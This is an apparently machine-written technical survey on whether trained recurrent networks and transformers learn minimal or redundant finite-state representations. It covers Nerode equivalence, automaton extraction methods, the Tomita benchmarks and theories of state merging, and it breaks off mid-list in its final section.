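# Minimal and redundant state representations in trained sequence models

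## States, histories and the smallest equivalent machine

A sequence model is a program that reads symbols one at a time and, after each, outputs either a classification of what it has read so far or a prediction of what comes next. Recurrent neural networks and transformers (the architecture behind today's large language models) are sequence models. Engineers train both by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical weights step by step to reduce its errors on examples. Many tasks that these networks learn need only a finite memory. For instance, to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, a network only needs to track whether the count so far is odd or even. Automata theory, the study of machines with finite memory, shows exactly how little memory a task needs. For every behaviour that a finite machine can produce, there is one smallest machine that produces it,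 unique up to the names of its states.

Gradient descent does not obviously favor the smallest equivalent machine. It lowers the error on the training examples, and a machine with redundant states can also have zero error. A trained network may learn the smallest machine, a larger one that uses several states for the same situation, or one that merges situations it should distinguish. Researchers have investigated which of these outcomes occurs by studying networks' internals, their outputs and the mathematics of training. This work all relies on a precise definition of a state.

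### Automata and equivalent histories

Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) gave a definition of the finite automaton that is still standard. An automaton over a given alphabet has a finite set of states S, a start state s₀, a set F of accepting states, and a table of moves M that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It is called *deterministic* because there is only one next state. The table extends from single symbols to strings by letting M(s, x) be the state the machine reaches if it starts in s and reads all of x. Then M(s, xy) = M(M(s, x), y), so the current state is all the machine needs from the past to process the rest of a string. The *history* is the string of symbols read so far. The machine accepts a history x if M(s₀, x) is in F and rejects it otherwise.

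Take the parity of a bit string, with "yes" for an odd number of ones. A machine with two states does the job: *even*, which is the start, and *odd*, which is accepting. A 0 leaves the state alone and a 1 switches it. But a machine with four states, which tracks the last symbol along with the parity, does the job equally well:

| State | Verdict | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
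| even, last symbol 0 (start) | no | even, last symbol 0 | odd, last symbol 1 |
| even, last symbol 1 | no | even, last symbol 0 | odd, last symbol 1 |
| odd, last symbol 0 | yes | odd, last symbol 0 | even, last symbol 1 |
| odd, last symbol 1 | yes | odd, last symbol 0 | even, last symbol 1 |

No test of its outputs, however long, could distinguish this machine from the two-state one. Rabin and Scott were not concerned about extra states. They remark that an actual machine may have billions of internal states, and that only the finiteness of the number matters for their theory.

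Nerode equivalence makes it possible to say how many states a task needs without referring to any particular machine. Two histories x and y are equivalent when xz and yz have the same yes-or-no answer for every continuation z, including the empty one. For parity, the histories 1 and 0111 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of 1s, so any continuation leaves them with the same parity. The histories 1 and 11 are not equivalent because their parities already differ. All bit strings fall into two classes, those with an odd number of 1s and those with an even number.

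By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can produce a behaviour if and only if the number of equivalence classes is finite, and that number is the fewest states such an automaton can have. Rabin and Scott give a short proof. If a correct machine reaches the same state after x and after y, it treats every continuation of the two alike, so x and y are equivalent. Histories in different classes must therefore lead to different states, and the machine needs at least one state per class. Conversely, the classes themselves can serve as states. The start state is the class of the empty history, the symbol a leads from the class of x to the class of xa, and a class is accepting if its histories are "yes" cases. The transition does not depend on which x one picks from the class, because any continuation of xa is also a continuation of x, so if x and y are equivalent then so are xa and ya.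 The result is the *minimal automaton*, with exactly one state per class.

Some behaviours have infinitely many classes. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of strings with n zeros, a one, and then n zeros again. Each number of opening zeros needs a different continuation to complete the string, so no finite machine can recognise the set. They also explain why the form of the theorem that uses fewer classes is due to Nerode. Myhill's version compares strings by what can come before them as well as after, and can produce up to r^r classes for a machine with r states.

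### Merging the larger parity machines

In the table above, the two *even* rows differ only in their names, as do the two *odd* rows. Merging each pair leaves the two-state machine. Other machines need a more general procedure, which starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rest, and splits a group whenever some symbol sends two of its members into different groups. Once no group can be split, states in the same group are equivalent and can be merged.

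A *prefix tree* is a much larger machine, with a separate state for every history in a dataset. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from such a tree to extract automata from recurrent networks. For all bit strings of at most two symbols, the parity tree has seven states, one each for the empty history, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Four have the verdict "no" (the empty history, 0, 00 and 11) and three have "yes". Merging the states that share a verdict leaves two states. Every move in the tree fits this merge, since a 0 always stays within a group and a 1 always leads to the other group. The result is the two-state parity machine, whose loops let it handle strings of any length.

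Merging the finite tree down to parity, however, generalises beyond the data, and the generalisation could have been wrong. The four-state machine already had a verdict for every string, and merging its states changed no verdicts. The tree has no branches below 00, so the data don't guarantee that every continuation would get the same verdict after 00 as after the empty history. Merrill and Tsilivis therefore distinguish minimisation, which preserves the verdict on every string, from state merging, which preserves only the verdicts on the data. Faithfully minimising the seven-state tree gives a five-state machine that accepts 1, 01 and 10 and rejects every string longer than two symbols. Merging an infinite tree over all bit strings would not require generalising, since its states already fall into the two Nerode classes.

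### Every correct machine maps onto the smallest one

The minimal automaton has a further property besides having the fewest states. Colcombet and Petrişan (2017), in *Automata Minimization*, describe it using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. They place every correct machine between two enormous ones. The first is the infinite prefix tree, which has a state for every history. The second has a state for every possible *behaviour*, meaning a list of verdicts on every continuation.

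Any correct machine has a map from histories to the states they reach, and a map from states to behaviours, where a state's behaviour is the list of verdicts on all continuations from it. Composing the two maps gives the same result for every correct machine, because each history goes to the list of correct verdicts on all its continuations. For parity, this combined map takes only two values. The states of the minimal automaton are the values that occur. In technical terms, the map from histories to behaviours *factors through* the minimal automaton, first by a map that covers all of its states and then by a map that never sends two of them to the same behaviour.

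To reduce a machine to its smallest equivalent, one discards the states that no history reaches and merges the states with identical futures. Colcombet and Petrişan prove that the two steps give the same result in either order.

Goguen (1972), in *Minimal Realization of Machines in Closed Categories*, proved the result that matters most for networks, which is that every machine with the right behaviour and only reachable states maps onto the minimal machine in exactly one way. For automata, if the history x reaches the state q, then q must map to the class of x. Since every state is reached by some history, this determines the whole map. An investigator who has found the states of a correct machine can therefore match them to the states of the task in only one way.

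This gives redundancy an exact meaning: it is the number of a machine's reachable states that go to the same minimal state. In the four-state parity machine two states go to *even* and two to *odd*. In the infinite prefix tree infinitely many go to each. The number can differ from one minimal state to the next, so a total count does not show where a machine is wasteful. (For a network that predicts a random process, the counterpart of a Nerode class is a causal state, a class of histories that give the same probabilities to all futures.)

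### The hidden state of a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries a vector, its *hidden state*, from one step to the next. Merrill and Tsilivis write the update as hᵢ₊₁ = f(hᵢ, wᵢ₊₁), where w is the new symbol. In the simplest kind of network, f multiplies the old vector and a vector for the new symbol by fixed matrices, adds the results, and applies the tanh function to keep each coordinate between −1 and 1. The output at each step depends only on the current vector. Formally, the network is an automaton that has possibly infinitely many states and uses f instead of a table of moves.

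If a network's outputs are right after every history, its hidden state always determines the minimal state. Suppose that the histories x and y lead to the same hidden state h. For any continuation z, the network starts from h and reads the same symbols in both cases, so it passes through the same vectors and ends with the same output. That output is right for both xz and yz, so their correct verdicts agree. Since this holds for every z, x and y are equivalent and correspond to the same minimal state.

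The proof requires the hidden state to include everything that the network carries forward. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with a separate memory cell, this includes the cell's contents. The proof also requires the network to be right after every history, however long. A perfect score on strings of up to 100 symbols covers only the continuations that keep the whole string within 100 symbols.

Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a chosen quantity from a network's activations. A probe that recovers the minimal state does not show that the network has found the minimal machine, because the minimal state is recoverable from *any* correct recurrent network, including one that stores its entire past. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and each step adds 1 for an input of 0 or 2 for an input of 1, then divides the result by three.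 Every history then has its own number, so parity is a function of that number, though a complicated one. The history 0 gives 1/3 (even), the history 1 gives 2/3 (odd) and the history 11 gives 8/9 (even), so no single threshold separates odd from even.

A network that gives every history its own hidden state can still be correct if its output layer is elaborate enough, though it would be as redundant as possible. So when a probe succeeds with a simple rule, its success tells us something about how the network arranges its states, but not how many there are. For parity, it may tell us nothing beyond the fact that the network is correct. Merrill and Tsilivis's networks have a linear output layer, which in a correct parity network is already a successful linear probe. Evidence of minimality has to show that equivalent histories lead to the *same* hidden state.

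### A transformer can look back

A transformer holds a vector at each position of the input, called the *residual stream*, and updates it layer by layer. The attention mechanism lets each position draw on the vectors at all earlier positions, so no single vector carries all the information that passes from earlier positions to later ones. The proof for recurrent networks fails at the sentence "the network starts on z from h", because the later positions also draw on everything before h.

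In one variant of parity, the correct output is "no" until a question mark arrives, and then it is the parity of the bits so far. A transformer could solve this by storing at each position only the bit there and its place in the string. At the question mark, attention would gather the ones from the whole string, and the remaining layers would work out whether their number is odd. (Training may or may not find such a solution.) Before the question mark, the histories 01 and 11 would then produce identical vectors at the last position in every layer, although they are not equivalent. A recurrent network with identical states after these two histories would give the same answer for both at the question mark, so one answer would be wrong.

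The theorem applies again if we define the transformer's state as everything later positions can read, which is the stored vectors of all earlier positions. But it then has very little content, because the store grows by one entry per symbol. Two histories of different lengths therefore never share a state, and every transformer is close to a prefix tree by construction. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses no internal state and defines a generative model as a function from the whole sequence to probabilities for the next symbol. For transformers, then, one can ask whether the network *behaves* the same way after equivalent histories, or whether its vectors at a given layer and position coincide after them, but a yes to either question does not settle the other.

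Rabin and Scott studied a similar contrast in 1959. Their one-way automaton reads each symbol once and needs no record of it afterwards, while their two-way automaton keeps the tape and can move back and forth over it. The two-way automata are no more powerful, because some one-way automaton can hold in a finite memory whatever a two-way automaton obtains by rereading. But the two-way automaton itself need not contain that compact memory. The comparison with transformers is limited, since a transformer consults all earlier positions at once and its store of vectors has no fixed size. Still, a transformer can behave perfectly even if one of its vectors lacks the minimal state.

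### Three measures of size

"How large is the machine inside this network?" can mean at least three things, and they come apart badly.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct states. It is nearly useless for real-valued vectors, because almost every history produces a vector that differs at least slightly from the others. Merrill and Tsilivis point to an exception, the saturated network, in which every coordinate of the state is −1 or 1. Such a network has finitely many states and is an automaton in the strict sense. But their networks have hidden states of 100 coordinates, so a saturated one could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

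Dimension, the number of independent directions that the states occupy, is separate from the number of states. The one-number network above has infinitely many states in one dimension, while a vector with 100 coordinates may take only two values. In some settings, dimension is the right measure. Colcombet and Petrişan apply their construction to weighted automata, whose states form a vector space and whose moves are linear maps, and the minimal machine is the one of least dimension. That dimension still depends on how the output is written and which moves are allowed. If parity is written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, a linear machine needs only one dimension, because it can start at 1 and multiply by −1 at each 1 in the input. If parity is written as 0 and 1, a linear machine needs two dimensions. If the moves may also add a constant, one dimension is enough again, using the map x → 1 −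 x. Goguen had noticed that machines with such *affine* moves can be simpler than any linear machine with the same behaviour. He also noted that for continuous machines in general, no convenient number measures the size of the state space, so minimality can still be defined through the maps but not as the smallest value of some number.

In practice, people count states using a *merge tolerance*, the distance below which two vectors count as one state. Suppose the four-state parity machine's states lie in a plane, with parity at ±1 on the horizontal axis and the last symbol at ±0.1 on the vertical axis. A tolerance below 0.2 gives four states, and one between 0.2 and 2 gives the correct two, one for each parity. If the last symbol is instead at ±5, a tolerance below 2 still gives four states, but one between 2 and 10 gives the wrong two. Each merged state then contains all histories with the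 same last symbol, whatever their parity, so the machine can't track parity even though it has the right number of states.

Merrill and Tsilivis guard against this by merging two states only if their verdicts agree and the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is the tolerance. For parity, the verdict check alone is enough. In tasks where two inequivalent histories can have the same current verdict, the protection depends on κ. In a saturated network with 100 coordinates, two different states have a cosine of at most 0.98, so a κ below 0.02 is safe, but the margin shrinks if the network is only roughly saturated. Also, a can be near b, and b near c, while a is far from c, so the result of merging can depend on the order in which the states are processed, as Merrill and Tsilivis acknowledge.

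### Conflation

*Conflation*, the opposite error to redundancy, is having one internal state, or one pattern of behaviour, for histories that are not equivalent. A recurrent network can have any amount of redundancy and still always be right. But if it conflates two histories, some continuation separates them, and on that continuation the network must be wrong after one of the two. A long enough test of the outputs can therefore reveal conflation, but not harmless redundancy.

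A single network can make both errors. Consider a machine that keeps only the last two symbols, with zeros in place of missing symbols, and outputs their parity. It has four states, like the correct machine in the table. It is redundant because the equivalent histories 01 and 10 lead to different states. It also conflates 000 and 100, which are not equivalent, by sending both to state 00. The machine is always right on strings of at most two symbols, but it is right on exactly half of the strings of each greater length.

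Vafa and colleagues name the two errors as they appear in a model's behaviour. A *compression error* occurs when a model accepts different continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. A *distinction error* occurs when it misses the continuations that distinguish two different states. A compression error is worse than redundancy alone, because duplicate states that accept different continuations cannot both be right. The two-symbol machine also makes a compression error, since it outputs "yes" when a 0 follows 01 and "no" when a 0 follows 10.

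Their example of cumulative Connect-4 shows that a model can conflate states and still almost always make legal moves. In this game, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the state is the number of disks in each column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh treats all states as the same. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of states, because the columns are rarely full.

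Whether a machine conflates histories depends on the task as well as the machine. *Learning automata and transducers* (Colcombet, Petrişan and Stabile, 2020) works through a small example with Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether chosen strings belong to the target set and by submitting hypotheses for correction. The target set contains only the string a. The algorithm's first complete hypothesis has two states and accepts every odd number of a's. This is the minimal machine for parity, but it is wrong for this target because it conflates the empty history with aa. The teacher returns the counterexample aaa, and the algorithm adds the continuation a to its list of tests. Appending a to the empty history gives a string in the target set, but appending it to aa does not, so the algorithm splits the state and obtains the correct three-state machine. L*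 thus reaches the minimal automaton by splitting conflated states, whereas merging a prefix tree reaches it by combining redundant ones.

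## Automata extracted from recurrent networks

A trained network can classify any string, so it can serve as the teacher for L*. Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the early 1990s, whether by querying the network this way, clustering its hidden states, or merging the states of a prefix tree. The usual benchmark is a set of seven languages (sets of strings) that Tomita published in 1982. They use a two-letter alphabet and their minimal automata have at most five states, so an extracted automaton is easy to check against the right answer.

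Extraction often returns exactly the minimal automaton. In most cases the procedure would have done so even if the network had not learned a minimal machine, so this is not good evidence that gradient descent finds minimal machines.

### Clustering hidden states

In 1991 and 1992, Giles and colleagues published the first method for extracting automata from recurrent networks, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026). *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the procedure that most later versions share. The procedure runs the trained network on many strings, collects the hidden vectors and clusters them. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton. To find the transition from a state on a given symbol, the procedure feeds that symbol to the network from the vectors in the cluster and checks which cluster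 the new vectors fall into. If they fall into several, it chooses the most common one. Finally, it minimises the automaton.

Omlin and Giles (1996) formed the groups by dividing the range of each coordinate into q equal intervals, making each box in the resulting grid a possible state. They used networks with eight hidden values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the same method with q = 2 on larger networks, the smallest of which gave 2⁵⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁵. After 1,000 seconds the automata were still incomplete and often had more than 60,000 states. On the strings they covered, they were often over 99 per cent accurate. But Weiss and colleagues note that with so many boxes, each hidden vector may have had one to itself; an automaton built that way is close to a prefix tree.

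The most popular alternative is k-means, which places k centres among the vectors, with k chosen in advance, and assigns each vector to its nearest centre. If k is too small, inequivalent histories end up in the same cluster and the automaton is wrong. Marzouk's rule of thumb is to choose a generous k and let minimisation remove the excess states. This is sensible if the aim is to recover the language, but minimisation also hides redundancy in the network's own states. If a network tracks the last symbol along with the parity, for example, four clusters give a four-state automaton and eight may give an eight-state one, but minimisation reduces both to two states.

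### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues instead use the network as the teacher for L*. Membership queries are easy to answer, since the network classifies the string. It is much harder to tell whether a proposed automaton A agrees with the network on every string. They approximate the answer with a second automaton, which they build by dividing the network's hidden space into regions, starting with a single region. They then explore the two automata in parallel from their start states and pair each region they reach with the state of A that the same string leads to.

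If the network classifies a string differently from A, that string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise A. A single region may also get paired with two different states of A. Because L* proposes only minimal automata, some continuation must separate the two states. The algorithm appends this continuation to the histories that led to the region and runs the network on the resulting strings. If the network classifies any of them differently from A, that string is another counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two. The process ends when the two automata agree or the time runs out, and it returns the latest A.

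The algorithm does not treat the opposite case, in which several regions are paired with one state of A, as a conflict. Weiss and colleagues remark that this case is not necessarily a problem, because their division into regions need not be minimal. They are right for their purpose, but redundancy would appear as several regions paired with one state, and the algorithm ignores such cases.

One network was trained on each of the seven Tomita languages, using gated recurrent units, which control how much of its old state the network keeps. Extraction recovered the right automaton for all seven, in under two seconds each. In 36 of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, extraction ended with exactly the language the network had been trained on. Marzouk later compared L*, k-means and the grid method on the Tomita languages, and L* was the fastest and most accurate.

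For three GRU networks with 50 hidden units per layer, trained on languages whose minimal automata have 10 states, the extracted automata had 11, 11 and 155 states. In query learning, an automaton that is too large always reflects wrong behaviour rather than redundancy, because L* separates two states only if the network classifies some continuation differently after each. A network that yields 155 states therefore distinguishes at least 155 classes of histories. It has learned a slightly different language, with rare errors that each need states of their own.

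Some of these errors had escaped ordinary testing. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100 per cent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Extraction soon revealed that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, the automaton proposed by L* had 134 states and classified the training strings almost at random.

### State merging

Merrill and Tsilivis wanted a method that doesn't require a set number of clusters or a teacher that compares whole automata. They trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units on each Tomita language, using 100,000 strings of length 100. The networks classified the string as inside or outside the language after every symbol. All of them reached 100 per cent accuracy, even on strings longer than the training strings.

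They drew a few hundred new strings of length 10, about half from the language, and built a prefix tree. Each state stores the network's classification and hidden vector for its prefix. The algorithm then merges pairs of states that have the same classification and whose hidden vectors have a cosine similarity above 1 − κ. The merged state keeps one of the two vectors and the transitions of both states. Finally, they minimise the resulting automaton.

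Merrill and Tsilivis obtained the following results over five random draws of 300 strings, with κ = 0.01. The sizes are those of the smallest automaton extracted, after minimisation.

| Tomita language | Strings in the language | Fewest states | State merging: states (accuracy) | k-means: states (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a's | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| 2 | ab repeated any number of times | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
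| 3 | an odd run of a's is always followed by an even run of b's | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| 4 | no aaa anywhere | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |
| 5 | even number of a's and even number of b's | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| 6 | numbers of a's and b's equal modulo 3 | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |
| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any may be absent) | 4 | 4 (99.62%) | 1 (57.35%) |

For Tomita 7, state merging recovered the exact automaton in three of the five runs, while k-means did little better than chance. (The counts leave out the dead state, for histories that no continuation can bring back into the language. Including it adds one state to every language except 5 and 6, which is how other studies arrive at a maximum of five.)

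The result for Tomita 2 depends heavily on κ. The history a is not in the language but can be completed to ab, whereas no continuation of b is in the language. Both have the verdict "no", so only the angle between their vectors can distinguish them. At κ = 0.5, which allows merging at angles of up to 60 degrees, the algorithm merged too much and returned an automaton that has the correct number of states, two, but accepts only the empty string. At κ = 0.4, or about 53 degrees, the automaton was correct and almost minimal. At κ = 0.01, or about 8 degrees, it was correct but highly redundant, and minimisation reduced it to the right two states.

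Some of the network's vectors for equivalent histories were more than 8 degrees apart. Its representation therefore counts as redundant under a strict tolerance and nearly minimal under a looser one.

### Minimisation hides redundancy

The main results in the table use the strict setting, κ = 0.01. For Tomita 2, the automaton extracted at this setting was highly redundant until the last step, minimisation, reduced it to the two states in the table. Minimisation returns the same automaton for a given language however many duplicate states it starts with. A correct entry in the table therefore confirms that the network had learned the language and that the extraction had not conflated any histories that the language distinguishes. It doesn't show whether the network had one vector or a thousand for each minimal state.

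Query learning has the same limitation, and it has no final step that could be left out to avoid it. For the one-number parity network from the previous section, with an output layer that makes it always correct, L* queries the empty history, 0, 1, 10 and 11, and its first hypothesis is the two-state parity machine. This hypothesis agrees with the network on every input, so no counterexample exists, and L* returns two states for a network with infinitely many. Weiss and colleagues present it as a virtue that their method never extracts an automaton more complicated than the network's language requires, but this guarantee also makes the method useless for measuring redundancy.

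Studying redundancy requires either the number of states *before* minimisation or the distances between the hidden vectors. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) takes the most direct approach, treating the hidden vectors as states and recording which vector each symbol leads to. Duplicate states remain visible in the extracted automaton, which makes it useful even without the paper's theory of why vectors merge, covered in the next section.

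Other recent work has mostly extended extraction to new kinds of inputs and automata. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks whose alphabet is very large or infinite, such as vectors of real numbers. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) deals with automata that read branching structures instead of strings. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* uses the clustering method of the 1990s to build accurate transducers, which are automata that output a string as they read one. It changes the network's architecture and training to make extraction easier, so a compact result would not show what ordinary training does. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 remain more informative about the number of states in an ordinary network.

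### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen objected that the extracted machine depends on how the observer divides the network's state space. If so, the automaton and its number of states before minimisation may reflect that division more than the network.

The one-number network illustrates the objection. At each step it adds 1 to its number if the input symbol is 0, or 2 if the symbol is 1, then divides by three. If we cut the number line at 2/3, every history that ends in 1 lies at 2/3 or above, and every other history lies below. The moves between these two regions are consistent, so we extract a two-state machine that records the last symbol. If we cut at 5/9, 2/3 and 8/9 instead, we get an equally consistent four-state machine that records the last two symbols. Finer cuts give machines with 8, 16 or 32 states. None of these is the parity machine, although the network's outputs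 are always right for parity. The observer's choice of cuts, not the network, determines which of these machines is extracted.

One approach, from Weiss and colleagues, splits a region of the network's state space only if the network's classifications differ after two histories that lead to it. This refines regions that are too coarse, which was the weakness of methods that fix the grid or the number of clusters beforehand. It doesn't help with redundancy, because identical classifications never cause a split, so duplicate states stay together.

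Another reply is Casey's 1996 proof, reported in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, that if a recurrent network *robustly* learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise), its state space must be organised to correspond with the automaton. This rules out cases like the one-number network, which isn't robust because a tiny disturbance after a long history can move its hidden state to a value that belongs to the opposite parity. But the correspondence still allows redundancy. The four-state parity network also corresponds to the minimal automaton, with two well-separated regions for each state, and moderate noise would not make it fail.

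Marzouk suggests that clustering might work in practice because trained networks tend to be smooth. Two vectors in the same cluster should stay close together after the next symbol, since the size of the network's weights limits how far apart they can move. But smoothness is not enough, because the network must bring equivalent histories together while keeping inequivalent ones apart. If every step brings all vectors closer together, the trace of early symbols fades exponentially, and Marzouk notes that all histories eventually become equivalent for the network. In the one-number network, each step shrinks distances to a third, so numbers that lie close together share their recent symbols but not necessarily their parity.

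*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) also cites a 1993 finding by Zeng and colleagues that clusters became unstable as strings got longer. Zeng and colleagues responded by changing the training, which a later section covers. Muškardin and colleagues also mention that Wang and colleagues found extracted automata to be more accurate than the networks on long strings. If so, the extracted automaton is an idealised version of the network, since it starts each step from a clean state while the network's errors accumulate.

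### Clusters compared with known automata

Experiments can partly settle whether Kolen's worry matters for real networks, and Muškardin and colleagues ran the largest one. They trained several kinds of recurrent network on each of 59 regular languages with known minimal automata of up to 12 states. They used 50,000 random words of up to 15 symbols as training data and stopped once a network had been perfect on the validation words for three passes in a row. They kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80 per cent accurate on a further test. For each network, they recorded about 10,000 hidden vectors, along with the state that the minimal automaton was in at the same moment.

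They call a clustering perfect if no cluster contains vectors from two different minimal states. If each minimal state had one compact cluster of vectors, k-means should succeed with k equal to n, the number of minimal states. It succeeded in only 49 of the 1,350 networks. With more clusters it did better:

| Number of clusters | Networks with a perfect clustering |
|---|---|
| n | 49 |
| 2n | 209 |
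| 4n | 432 |
| 6n | 629 |
| 8n | 783 |

Muškardin and colleagues conclude that the networks learn non-minimal representations. Every automaton they extracted from a perfect clustering was larger than the minimal automaton and could be minimised to it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though the conclusion may well be right. Setting k to 4n leads to an automaton with about 4n states because k determines the number of clusters. Smaller clusters are also more likely to be pure whatever the network does. In the extreme case, the mean shift algorithm was perfect in 1,331 networks, but it sometimes divided about 2,500 vectors into over 1,400 clusters, so it hardly grouped them at all. K-means also works best on round clusters. If the vectors for one minimal state form a long, curved cloud, k-means may need several centres to cover it even though the cloud is in one piece.

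Another clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, joins vectors through chains of near neighbours, so it can keep a long cloud whole. At one typical setting, it found an average of 99 clusters per network, for automata with an average of 8.5 states. Across settings, the average number of clusters ranged from 69 to 210, always far above 8.5. The vectors for a single minimal state therefore seem to lie in many separate groups, at least at the distances that Muškardin and colleagues tried.

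Some of this redundancy may come from the architecture. Muškardin and colleagues show how to set the weights of a simple recurrent network by hand to imitate a given automaton. Their construction has one cluster for every *move* of the automaton (a pair of a state and a symbol), because a single layer of this kind can't implement all automata with one unit per state. For parity this gives four clusters, which match the states of the four-state machine in the previous section. Muškardin and colleagues then added noise to such networks, retrained them and kept the 95 that reached perfect accuracy. At its default setting, DBSCAN found about 25 clusters for automata with an average of 7 states. This is close to the number of moves, so retraining restored accuracy without removing the duplicates.

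### Groups of minimal states

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, found what looks like the opposite of redundancy. They trained recurrent networks on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and then trained decoders (called probes in this report) to read the minimal state from the hidden vector. The decoders were not very accurate, and were less accurate for larger automata. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones.

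Michalenko and colleagues then merged some of the minimal states into "superstates", so that the decoder no longer had to tell them apart. A greedy algorithm tried merging each pair, kept the merge that raised the decoder's accuracy most, and repeated this. Merging states always makes the task easier because there are fewer answers to choose from, so they compared the greedy merges with random ones. The greedy merges gave clearly higher accuracy, and a few were usually enough for the decoder to reach high accuracy. Many of the merges also made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the first merges joined two states that each read a run of letters but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, they tended to join states at the same position in the string.

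The networks may conflate the merged states, or the decoders may be too weak to tell them apart. If a recurrent network is always right, a powerful enough decoder must be able to distinguish the states. Michalenko and colleagues tried a decoder with far more parameters than it should need, and it never reached zero error even on its own training data. A decoder of that size can in principle fit any labels, as long as vectors with different labels are different. Its failure suggests that some vectors for different minimal states were identical, or so close together that the decoder's training couldn't separate them. Identical vectors would mean that the network conflates the states, but very close vectors might not, because a tiny difference between them can still grow over later steps.

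Conflation is the more likely explanation, given how the networks were trained. Each was trained on only 1,000 strings and had to reach only a threshold accuracy. If the training strings rarely include a continuation that separates two minimal states, a network can merge the states with almost no loss of accuracy. The results of Muškardin and colleagues fit this account. They trained networks on fifty times as many strings, with a stricter stopping rule, and a linear decoder recovered every minimal state without error in 1,235 of the 1,350 networks. Their languages included one from Michalenko and colleagues. This is not a controlled comparison, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the languages and the types of network, but it does show that recurrent networks don't generally merge minimal states into groups.

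A more direct test would take two histories that the decoder confuses, append a continuation that should separate them, and check whether the network itself misclassifies one. Such a failure might look like the one in the email network of Weiss and colleagues, which accepted "25.net". A network would accept this string, which has no @, if it treated letters before the @ in the same way as letters after it. Theirs was a different network trained on a different language, so the example doesn't confirm the result of Michalenko and colleagues, but it shows that a network with a perfect test score can still make this kind of mistake.

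### Further training reduces the count

The best evidence that training itself removes redundant states comes from Merrill and Tsilivis. Their networks reached 100 per cent accuracy within one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about 20 more. At each stage they extracted an automaton and counted its states before minimisation. For Tomita 1 to 6, but not Tomita 7, the count tended to fall as training went on, although with some sharp upward jumps.

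Kolen's objection is weaker here because the comparison applies the same extraction procedure to earlier and later versions of the same network. A different κ would change the counts, and might change how fast they fall, but the observer's choices can't explain why a later version has fewer states than an earlier one.

The extracted automata improved as the count fell. For Tomita 1 to 6, their size after minimisation came down to the correct minimum with enough training. For Tomita 6, Merrill and Tsilivis needed far fewer strings to extract the right automaton after 20 passes than after 2, even though the network's accuracy was 100 per cent both times. If the vectors for all histories had been drawing closer together, the algorithm would have started to conflate inequivalent histories, and the automata would have become wrong. The vectors for equivalent histories must therefore have moved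 closer together while inequivalent ones remained distinguishable.

Merrill and Tsilivis call this *implicit merging*, and suggest that it happens because the network's weights keep growing and push its hidden state towards saturation. The merging was still incomplete when training ended. After all 22 passes, the network for Tomita 2 still gave a highly redundant automaton at the strict tolerance.

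## Theories of why gradient descent merges states

The networks of Merrill and Tsilivis kept losing states after reaching perfect accuracy. The training loss alone can't explain this, because it depends only on a network's outputs, which are the same for a minimal network and a correct redundant one. If training tends to produce one rather than the other, either the engineers added a penalty to the loss or the training procedure has an *implicit bias*, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with equal loss.

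Theorists have attributed the bias toward merging states to the continuity of networks, the growth of their weights and, in linear networks, small initial weights. None of these explanations implies a general preference for the smallest machine.

### How two hidden vectors merge

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, by van Rossem and Saxe, gives the most detailed account, using recurrent networks that learn parity. Hidden vectors have many coordinates, so two of them are unlikely to coincide by chance. But suppose two histories have nearby vectors and the same correct output, and the network is right only after the first. Because the network is continuous, nearby vectors give similar outputs, so moving the second vector towards the first improves the second output. Gradient descent may therefore merge the two vectors, even though the loss doesn't directly reward merging.

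Van Rossem and Saxe turn this intuition into a model of just two histories, with hidden vectors h₁ and h₂ that training can move freely. For each continuation in the training data, a smooth function takes the hidden vector to the network's output after that continuation. Training can change these functions freely too. Because h₁ and h₂ are close, the model treats each function as linear between them. The loss is the mean squared error, and the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small. The outcome depends on four quantities:

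- D is the squared distance between h₁ and h₂.
- P is the squared distance between the network's outputs after the two histories, averaged over the N continuations that follow both of them in the data.
- T is the same average for the correct outputs, or targets.
- r = N·τ_y/τ_h, where 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are the rates at which training changes the hidden vectors and the output functions.

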